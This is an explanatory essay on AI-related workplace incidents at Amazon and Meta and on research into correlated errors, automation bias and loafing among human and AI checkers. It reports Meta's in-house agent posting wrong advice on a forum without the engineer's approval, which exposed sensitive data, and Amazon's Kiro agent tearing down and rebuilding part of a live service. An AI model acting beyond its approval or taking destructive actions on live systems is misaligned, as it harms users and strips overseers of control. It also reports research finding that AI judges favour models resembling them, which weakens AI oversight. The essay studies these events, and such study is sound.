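The engineer could have opened the page, asked its owner, or tried the change on a test system first. Amazon has not said whether the engineer did any of these, or how urgent the work was. Whether this was a verification lapse depends on what the engineer could have expected to lose.

Suppose the advice had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and a check would have caught the error four times in five. If a mistake could lead to 120,000 lost orders, as in the March 2 outage, checking would save an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 120,000 = 96 orders, which easily justifies half an hour's work. If safeguards would normally stop a mistake after 50 lost orders, checking would save an average of only 0.04 orders. By Amazon's account, its systems let the error have "broader impact than it should have". The engineer may therefore have had good reason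 to expect a small loss, and skipping the check could have been sensible despite the outcome.

The system that deployed the change was the last place to stop the error. A second reviewer or an automated test might have rejected the change, and a gradual release might have limited the damage. Amazon has not said which safeguard was missing or failed.

After the outages, Amazon reportedly began a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to document their changes, pass automated reliability checks and, according to NDTV, get two reviews before deployment. Such checks can stop a bad change whether the idea came from an AI tool, a colleague or the engineer, but they don't correct the wiki. Amazon said it had "addressed the issue and updated internal guidance", but didn't say whether anyone had fixed the page.

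### User error or AI

The strongest evidence against Amazon's account is an edit to its own meeting document. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the *Financial Times* saw two versions. The earlier one named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but that reference was removed before the meeting.

CNBC also obtained internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, acknowledged that the company had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI. He also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* cites the *Financial Times*, which similarly listed the use of AI tools without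 established safeguards as a contributing factor.

Amazon replied that the reporting was inaccurate and that the *Financial Times* had already corrected some of it. But the document and the denial may both be largely true. The document covered several months, while Amazon was describing outages within a single week. An "AI-assisted change" could also be one that an engineer made by hand on an AI tool's advice, which would not count as "AI-written code". Someone may have removed the reference to correct a mistake or to avoid embarrassment, and no public evidence shows which.

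Amazon also denied a *Financial Times* report that it had made junior and mid-level engineers get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. The safety reset may explain some of the confusion, because it seems to have required more review of all changes to critical systems, whether a person or an AI suggested them.

Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because by the company's own account the engineer was following an AI tool's advice. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, summarizes that account by saying that the tool read stale documents and gave the engineer bad advice, which then broke the live system because it lacked safeguards. He calls this "not the defense Amazon thinks it is". Amazon's claim is mainly about why the error spread so far, and equally bad advice from a colleague might have spread just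 as far. That is a good reason to improve the safeguards, but the tool still helped cause the mistake, even if it did not determine the size of the outage.

Quinn, who advises companies on their Amazon cloud bills, thinks Amazon usually handles its failures well and becomes defensive only when AI is involved. The March post was Amazon's second rebuttal of the *Financial Times* in three weeks. The first concerned an outage in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro tore down and rebuilt part of a live cloud service. In that post, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and described its "Correction of Error" process, in which staff review incidents together to learn from them. Such a review of the wiki incident would probably answer most of the open questions, but Amazon has not released one.

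### How the story grew

Amazon seems to have changed a sentence in its post. On March 12, Roytburg quoted it as referring to advice that "an agent" had inferred, but the post now reads "an AI tool". The difference matters a little because an agent can act on its own, while a tool may only answer questions.

The headline on Roytburg's article attributed the website's crash to advice from the wiki, a connection Amazon had not made. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* strengthened that connection. It describes the six-hour outage, then the engineer and the wiki, and continues, "The result: lost orders, revenue impact, and a reputational hit." A reader would naturally conclude that the outdated page had shut down the checkout for six hours. *Governing AI Agents* also presents the senior reviews of AI-assisted changes as fact, without mentioning Amazon's denial.

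Claw Times, a site that covers AI agents, left out the engineer. It said the agent took the old wiki page as an instruction and "executed changes that brought down parts of the retail site". It cited Fortune, but Roytburg's Fortune article included Amazon's sentence about the engineer. The writer may have been thinking of the Kiro incident, in which Kiro did change a live system.

Claw Times then argued that a person who reads outdated documents senses that something is off and asks a colleague, while an agent does not pause. Leaving out the engineer made that argument easier, because in Amazon's account the engineer followed the bad advice. But the engineer may have seen only the tool's answer, and not the old page that might have raised suspicion.

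Accio described documentation with "deprecated API endpoints and outdated security protocols", meaning old connection points between programs and old rules for protecting them. Amazon's statement contains no such details. Details like these can make a claim look better researched than it is, as can the date and sample that a website attached to the missing IBM study.

These examples can't show how often retellings went wrong, and many outlets repeated Amazon's account correctly. But the three changes made the outage larger, the agent more independent and the fault more specific, all of which made the story a better warning about AI agents. A writer could have avoided each change by rereading Amazon's short statement.

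### The answer on Meta's forum

At Meta, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Information, a technology news site, first reported this based on internal messages and an incident report.

An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, Meta staff could see sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to view. Meta classified the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

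Reports differ on who followed the advice. ContentGrip's *Meta’s rogue AI agent incident shows why autonomous systems still need guardrails* says it was the person who had asked the question, while other reports mention only "another" or "a second" employee, who could be the same person.

*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reproduces a report by The Verge that includes Meta's reply. Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, said that the agent had only answered a question and that a person could have given the same bad advice. Clayton added that the employee had known the answer came from a bot, citing a disclaimer on the post and the employee's own reply in the thread. According to Clayton, the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks".

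People also give bad advice, as Clayton says, but The Verge pointed out that a person might have tested the answer before sharing it. The engineer who asked for the analysis might also have spotted the error, but the agent removed that check by posting without approval. It isn't clear whether the engineer even meant to share the answer.

Readers could tell from the disclaimer that a machine had written the answer, but not whether anyone had tested it. The employee may have trusted the answer because of automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves) or because answers on the forum had usually been right.

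Meta has not published the question, the answer or the change the employee made. If the employee knew the change would affect access to data, it would almost certainly have been worth testing it first or checking afterwards who could see the data. If the advice seemed to concern something else, the employee had much less reason to check.

This story also changed in retelling. ACS, an Australian computing society, wrote that the agent itself had "inadvertently provided access" to the data and that SEV1 was Meta's highest rating. SEV1 is not Meta's highest rating, but the mistake is easy to make because Sev 1 is the most severe level at Amazon. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, refers to "Meta's OpenClaw". The agent was actually an in-house Meta tool that resembled OpenClaw, which is open-source.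 A language model wrote that part of the entry, and the OECD labels it as AI-generated, much as Meta had labelled the forum post. Anyone using the database to count incidents by product could attribute this one to the wrong software.

### Passing on an old record and writing a new one

Amazon's tool drew its advice from an existing wiki page. The tool's answer may have hidden where the advice came from and how old it was, but anyone who opened the page could have seen its age, because wikis normally keep an edit history.

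Meta's agent wrote a new answer that was wrong from the day it appeared, so checking its date would not have revealed the error. A reader could have found the error only by testing the advice or asking someone who knew the system. However, Meta has not said what the agent based its answer on, so an outdated document may have caused this incident too.

Requiring approval before an agent posts might have stopped the error at Meta, but probably not the one at Amazon, where nothing suggests that the tool gave its advice without permission. Correcting old pages would have helped at Amazon, but it would have helped at Meta only if the agent had used an old page.

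A wrong answer on a forum can also mislead people long after the incident that exposed it. If Meta left the post up unchanged, an employee or another agent could find it in a search a year later, when it would look like any other company record. Meta has not said whether it deleted or corrected the post.

Neither company appears to have published a fuller account since. In October 2026, Amazon revised its guidance and now tells engineers to embrace AI but also to recognize when it does not help (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). The outages may have influenced that advice, but no public evidence connects the two.

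## When two checkers miss the same error

At Amazon, an AI tool relied on an outdated wiki page, and the engineer who read its advice didn't catch the mistake either. Organizations often count on a second checker to catch what the first one misses. This works less well when the two make *correlated errors*, meaning that they get the same items wrong more often than they would by chance.

### What a second checker adds

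Suppose a person and a model both check the same set of wrong claims. The person misses a share h of them and the model misses a share m. The share that both miss is

hm + r√(h(1−h)m(1−m))

The first part, hm, is what chance alone would produce. In the second part, r is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the person is no more likely to miss an error that the model has missed, and it rises as their misses coincide more often. The table shows four cases in which the model misses 20% of errors:

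| Person misses | r | Both miss | Share of the model's misses that the person catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 20% | 0% |

In the first two rows, each checker misses 20% of errors. When r is 0, both checkers miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors. When r is 0.5, the formula adds 0.5 × 0.16 = 8%, so 12% of errors get past both checkers, three times as many.

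People often check less after a machine has checked, and the person in the last two rows does the same. With r at 0.5, both now miss the same 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 20% of the errors. That is the model's own miss rate, so the person catches none of the errors that the model misses, and r can't go any higher at these miss rates.

The last column is also the d in the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, p × d × L > c. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and a model catches four errors in five, about 0.4% of claims are still wrong after its check. A person's half-hour check is then worthwhile only if a mistake would cause a loss worth more than 156 hours of work when r is 0, or 312 hours when r is 0.5. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which become more common if a team rejects a claim whenever either checker objects.

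### How a shared source makes misses coincide

Two checkers who rely on the same outdated page will both miss any error the page repeats, however careful they are. Suppose 100 claims are wrong, and both checkers compare them with a wiki page that repeats 10 of the errors. Both miss those 10, and each independently misses one in nine of the other 90. Each then misses 20 in total, and about 11 of those are missed by both, so the correlation between their misses (r) is about 0.44.

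Suppose the person instead compares the claims with the live system, no more carefully than before. The person misses one in nine of all 100 claims, but independently of the model. Only about two claims now get past both checkers, and r is zero. Reading the wiki page more carefully could not have achieved this, because even a perfect reader would have missed the 10 errors the page repeats. A separate source helped Kwon's agents in the same way when they could compare a stored note with a staff directory.

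The working paper *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* argues that an AI's advice is useful only to the extent that it adds to what the person already knows. It also covers correlation neglect, in which people treat overlapping information as independent.

### Programs that people wrote separately

Checkers can also miss the same errors without sharing a source or talking to each other. The best-known evidence comes from *N-version programming*, in which several people separately write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

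Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

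Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if their failures were independent. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all 323. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably have had none in common.

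When failures are this rare, even a small r makes joint failures much more common. Two programs that each fail on one in a thousand inputs would both fail on one in a million if r were 0, but on about one in ten thousand if r were 0.1.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' mathematical knowledge, not the specification. They suggested that ordinary testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions.

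Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent the method, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the students in the experiment had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiment had produced different results.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA team had counted faults but reported no test of whether failures were independent. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed much of the design, which left the programs less room to differ. Knight and Leveson also argued that people who write tests are likely to share the misconceptions of people who write programs.

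The strongest support for their side is a later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). It also found that failures were not independent. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, were both co-authors.

Voting did reduce failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and the average vote among three programs failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one. The gap between 40 and one matters most for systems such as aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems need.

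Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Among 48 programs that passed the initial tests, two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. Unlike Knight and Leveson, Ron et al. traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

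Using several models helps more than using one model several times. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all the programs, voting gave less than 30%.

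### Language models that make the same mistakes

Two large studies in 2025 found that language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues), compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the first, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On the second, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

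These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of r. They matter because a team that compares two answers will notice an error only if the answers differ.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Nine models also judged other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate.

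Mistakes in the answer keys might explain part of this pattern. If two models give the right answer but the key is wrong, they seem to share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test where small models estimated quantities. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error by only about 5%. Errors from different models correlated at about 0.65. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around the same wrong value, so averaging them would remove the random variation but not the underlying error.

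Newer studies have found shared errors in most of the settings they examined. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models, including the now-old GPT-4o, had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that 17 models that interpret images carried no more weight than three independent voters would. Their correlation averaged 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families, so switching to another developer's model helped only modestly.

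Adding more models may not help much either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but a wrong answer often won the vote.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found average values of r between 0.38 and 0.46. On one set of 480 questions, all 15 were wrong on 3.3% of them, about 30 times what a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. A team that measures r for two checkers therefore can't assume that a third or fourth will catch what they miss.

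### People paired with models

A person and a model seem to share fewer errors than two models do. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five image-recognition models label 4,800 distorted pictures. They estimated that confidence in the possible labels had a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a model, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two models. These figures don't measure how often both missed the same picture, so they can't be used directly in the formula for joint misses.

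The study also derived when a mixed pair should do best. Let a and b measure how clearly each member distinguishes the right label from the wrong ones, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The strength of the pair is

√((a² + b² − 2ρab) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

If two checkers each have a strength of 1 (a = b = 1), a person and a program with ρ = 0.4 have a combined strength of 1.20, while two people or two programs with ρ = 0.7 have 1.08. If the program's strength rises to 1.5, the mixed pair reaches 1.56 and two programs reach 1.63. With these correlations, two programs outperform a mixed pair once programs are about 27% stronger than people. In the experiment, likewise, mixed pairs beat both two-person and two-program pairs only when people and programs were about equally accurate.

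Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured shared errors on 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was a lie or an agent's plan was unsafe. They compared the most common answer from three people with the answers of a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model. The people's most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. That answer and Sonnet's were both wrong on 22% of questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and models, and 0.60 for the two models.

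If these correlations (r) also applied to two checkers who each miss 20% of errors, a person and a model would both miss 10.6% of errors, while two models would both miss 13.6%. The person would be a slightly better second checker, but that advantage would disappear if the person missed 30% of errors instead of 20%.

It also seems to disappear when people see a model's suggestions first. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three candidate answers from Sonnet. Those raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. That raises r from about 0.4 to about 0.6, so these people shared about as many errors with Sonnet as another model would. The researchers can't be sure that the suggestions caused this, because they had no record of assigning raters at random.

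The overlap also depends on the task. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared two specially trained models with a panel of 48 experts on 89 research proposals. The models and the panel were both wrong on 20, close to the 19 expected by chance. But the sample was small, and the panel was right on only 37 proposals. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), people's and models' prediction errors were positively correlated. Prompts meant to make the models err differently from people made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

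Even when a person and a model make different mistakes, someone has to work out which is right. In the study by Shi and colleagues, a perfect way of choosing between people's answers and Sonnet's would have reached 78% accuracy. They tried many automatic methods of choosing, mostly by comparing confidence, and on average these did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. A team checking records may have an easier option, which is to look at the original source when the two disagree.

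### What nobody has measured for written records

No study seems to have measured how often people and models miss the same errors in an organization's stored records. The closest work is on fact-checking AI-written text. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that combining AI and human ratings based on the AI's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. People relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They relied on it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence, perhaps because they then had to reach their own conclusion.

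A result from Shi and colleagues suggests how a poor source can spread errors between checkers. On 300 factual questions, raters' accuracy fell by 26 points when they saw candidate answers from a model that couldn't search the web. Nobody recorded whether the raters did their own searches, so it isn't clear whether the model's answers replaced a better source.

For company records, r could be higher than the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured, because an outdated page can mislead both checkers. It could be lower if the person remembers something that was never written down, such as the replacement of an old server.

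A firm could measure its own r by planting 100 errors in copies of its records and having a person and a model check them separately. If each missed about 20, an r of 0 would mean they missed about four of the same errors, and an r of 0.5 would mean about 12. Repeating the test with the person checking against the live system would show how much a separate source helps.

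## How people and models check each other's work

Checkers can miss the same errors even when they work separately. At work, most also know that a colleague or a program has already checked or soon will. If this makes them less careful, the second check adds less than the joint-miss formula predicts from how well each does alone. Psychologists have studied this effect with pilots' automatic aids, chemical plant controls, hospital drug checks and, more recently, AI advice.

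### Students flying with an automatic aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) describe a well-known experiment on automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to stay on target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

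The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six, and it gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows how many events of each kind the students handled correctly, on average:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
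| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka does not list the 6.0, but it follows from the totals. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% as their success rate on the unannounced events, where the averages imply 59%. Someone may have copied the wrong figure.)

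In the 1999 study, students with the aid did better over all 100 events than students without it. The paper's abstract says that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the gap should "set off alarm bells of concern about modern cockpit design". Whether it should depends on how often an aid fails and how serious each failure is. If the students had kept responding in the same way, the aid would have had to fail on about 20 of the 100 events, instead of 12, before they were better off without it. This estimate counts every event equally, but in a real cockpit one unannounced fault could matter more than dozens of late radio calls.

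The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, but it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. They also reported as much effort as the students without an aid, so people may check less without noticing.

### Sharing the job with a partner

Airliners have two pilots, so Skitka repeated the task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The crews missed an average of 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If both members of a pair had watched as well as a student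 working alone, and had missed events independently, the pair would have missed about 10%. The multiplication problems may explain part of the difference, since the second student was often looking elsewhere.

Skitka also tried three kinds of training. Ordering students to verify every instruction made no clear difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Crews who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 of six instead of 3.84. None of the training reduced the number of events crews missed when no instruction appeared, and a missing instruction is harder to notice than a displayed one is to check.

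A 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier and colleagues also found no obvious advantage for teams (cited in Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, 2016). Neither study measured how much effort each person put into checking. Researchers have to count each person's checks to detect *social loafing*, which is when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone.

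Cymek and colleagues had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses by opening two readings for each. Some people did this alone. Others shared the task with a partner behind a screen who saw the same diagnoses, and neither could tell what the other had checked. People working alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner each checked 85. Between them, the two partners fully checked 125 different diagnoses on average, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone.

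Judging by the averages in Cymek and colleagues' study, loafing removed about half the benefit of a second person, although they conclude that it can cancel the benefit fully. This estimate compares the pairs with the roughly 137 diagnoses they would have covered if both partners had worked as hard as people do alone and had chosen independently which ones to check. With so few participants, the true loss could be much larger or smaller. The trend over time is more worrying, because the pairs' advantage came mostly in the first eight minutes or so. After that, people working alone checked more and people with partners checked slightly less. A 48-minute session can't show what would happen over a working day.

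The automated system in that experiment never failed, but systems in other experiments did. In Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel's *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), people with a partner checked less than people alone and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people alone, and the pairs together found no more failures than one person working alone.

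Both experiments also included a group who expected to be told afterwards how well each person had done. This reduced loafing in Manzey and colleagues' study. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, it brought people with partners up to the level of people working alone, and the pairs together then did better than individuals. Firms that require two approvals could try this by recording what each reviewer opened and which errors each missed, not just that both approved.

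The presence of other people can also increase effort. Skitka cites a 1920 experiment by Floyd Allport in which 93% of people came up with more word associations with others present than alone. People may also work harder if they expect their partner to do badly, which psychologists call *social compensation*. Domeinski and colleagues looked at both effects in a 2007 monitoring study, but according to Cymek and colleagues, people with a partner again made fewer checks than people working alone.

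### Can an extra checker make things worse?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could leave the sites less secure. He gave three reasons. One fault, such as a guard who secretly works for the attackers, can defeat the whole force. Guards may shirk because they count on one another, and an organization that feels well protected may take more risks.

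Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another but showed how much Sagan's result depends on an assumption about shirking. Suppose each of n guards has a chance e of stopping an attack. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one stops it is

1 − (1 − e)^n

Sagan's model starts with e at 75% and takes 15 percentage points off every guard's chance for each guard added. Bunn instead multiplied e by 0.85 for each addition, or by 0.95 if guards shirk only a little. The formula gives these results:

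| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The collapse at six guards comes entirely from subtracting a fixed amount until nothing is left. Bunn thought this implausible, since many sites around the world employ large guard forces. He also pointed out that guards may be more effective in larger groups. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and they might stay if they had more colleagues with them.

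Neither Sagan nor Bunn had data on how much guards shirk. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three reasons, but a simulation can only show what follows from its rules. Bunn suggested measuring how guard forces of different sizes perform in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage.

The disagreement matters less than it seems for an organization that wants a second reader for its records, because two checkers catch more errors than one in every column. A lone checker who catches 75% of errors does as well as a pair only if having a partner cuts each member's rate to 50%. Shirking would have to be severe to cause that drop by itself, but the pair is more likely to lose its advantage if both checkers also rely on the same outdated page.

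### Two nurses and one syringe

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. In an independent double check, each nurse separately confirms the drug, dose and other details. On a busy ward, the first nurse often just tells the second what the dose should be, and the second expects to find that dose.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies of the practice, and their quality varied considerably. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), one of the few randomized trials, found that pairs of nurses detected more planted errors than single nurses did, although many pairs still missed them.

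A larger trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals through two-hour simulations with planted errors. Every nurse worked under both systems. The last column of the table shows what two nurses would have caught if each had done as well as a nurse checking alone and they had missed errors independently:

| Nurses | One nurse caught | Two nurses caught | Two independent nurses would catch |
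|---|---|---|---|
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |

The more experienced nurses came close to the ideal. The early-career nurses gained nothing, and their apparent drop from 73% to 67% is small enough to be chance. They also showed clear signs of loafing, detecting 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The first checker has nobody else's work to rely on, so they seem to have loafed simply because they knew someone would check after them.

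Part of the difference between the groups may be luck, because the experienced nurses started from a lower rate and had more room to improve. Double checks took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs. The extra time is probably worthwhile for a powerful drug given to a child. The researchers doubt that double checks are worth requiring for every drug, and suggest making nurses better at checking alone.

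### What happens on average when people work with AI

Most research on people and AI measures how well the two perform together rather than how carefully either one checks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks as different as diagnosing disease and spotting fake reviews, it divided each difference in performance by the typical spread of the scores, giving a measure called Hedges' g. A g of 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

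People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On average, an organization that cared only about the scores would have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

Results varied widely around the average. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Tasks that involved choosing between set options showed a loss (−0.27). Creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but this came from only 34 results and could be chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

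Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. In another, people identified birds. They were right 81% of the time alone and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

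A little arithmetic shows why a weaker reviewer so easily does harm. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right a share a of the time. A reviewer overrules a share w of its wrong answers and a share v of its right ones. The review improves on the model only if

w × (1 − a) > v × a

With the hotel reviews, the model was right 73% of the time (a = 0.73), so people had to be at least 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one to avoid making things worse. If a model is right 95% of the time, the reviewer has to be at least 19 times as likely. As models improve, reviewers must therefore get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer who can look up the answer may manage this easily, but one who goes by whether the answer sounds plausible probably won't.

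Most of the AI systems in that analysis were older kinds that classify or predict rather than write text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. The overall pattern barely changed. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

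Only 171 of those results included the AI working alone, so the second figure is much less certain than the first. The experiments also had to pass peer review to be included, which takes time, so many of the tested models are now out of date. If newer models outperform people by a wider margin, the loss from adding a person could be larger today, though that also depends on how people now use the models.

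Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show an effect. In the later analysis, explanations from the AI were associated with larger improvements over people alone, which the 2024 analysis had not found. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as leads for further experiments, because tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways from those that aren't.

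In the new analysis, people and models shared the work of checking. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different family of models checked a larger sample. The two sets of agents largely agreed, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may make similar errors, so agreement does not show that the numbers are right.

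### People judging answers that are sometimes wrong

Reviewing an AI's answer is hardest for someone who doesn't know the subject. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias* using GPT-4, a 2023 model. They told people that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people answered two-choice questions chosen to be hard without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 got 75% of them right. People estimated how likely each answer was, discussed the question with GPT-4, and then estimated again. Half of them first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both answers. Reading the arguments made people more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but it did not help overall. GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong, so to break even, the average benefit of doubting it on a question it got wrong had to be three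 times the average harm of doubting it on a question it got right.

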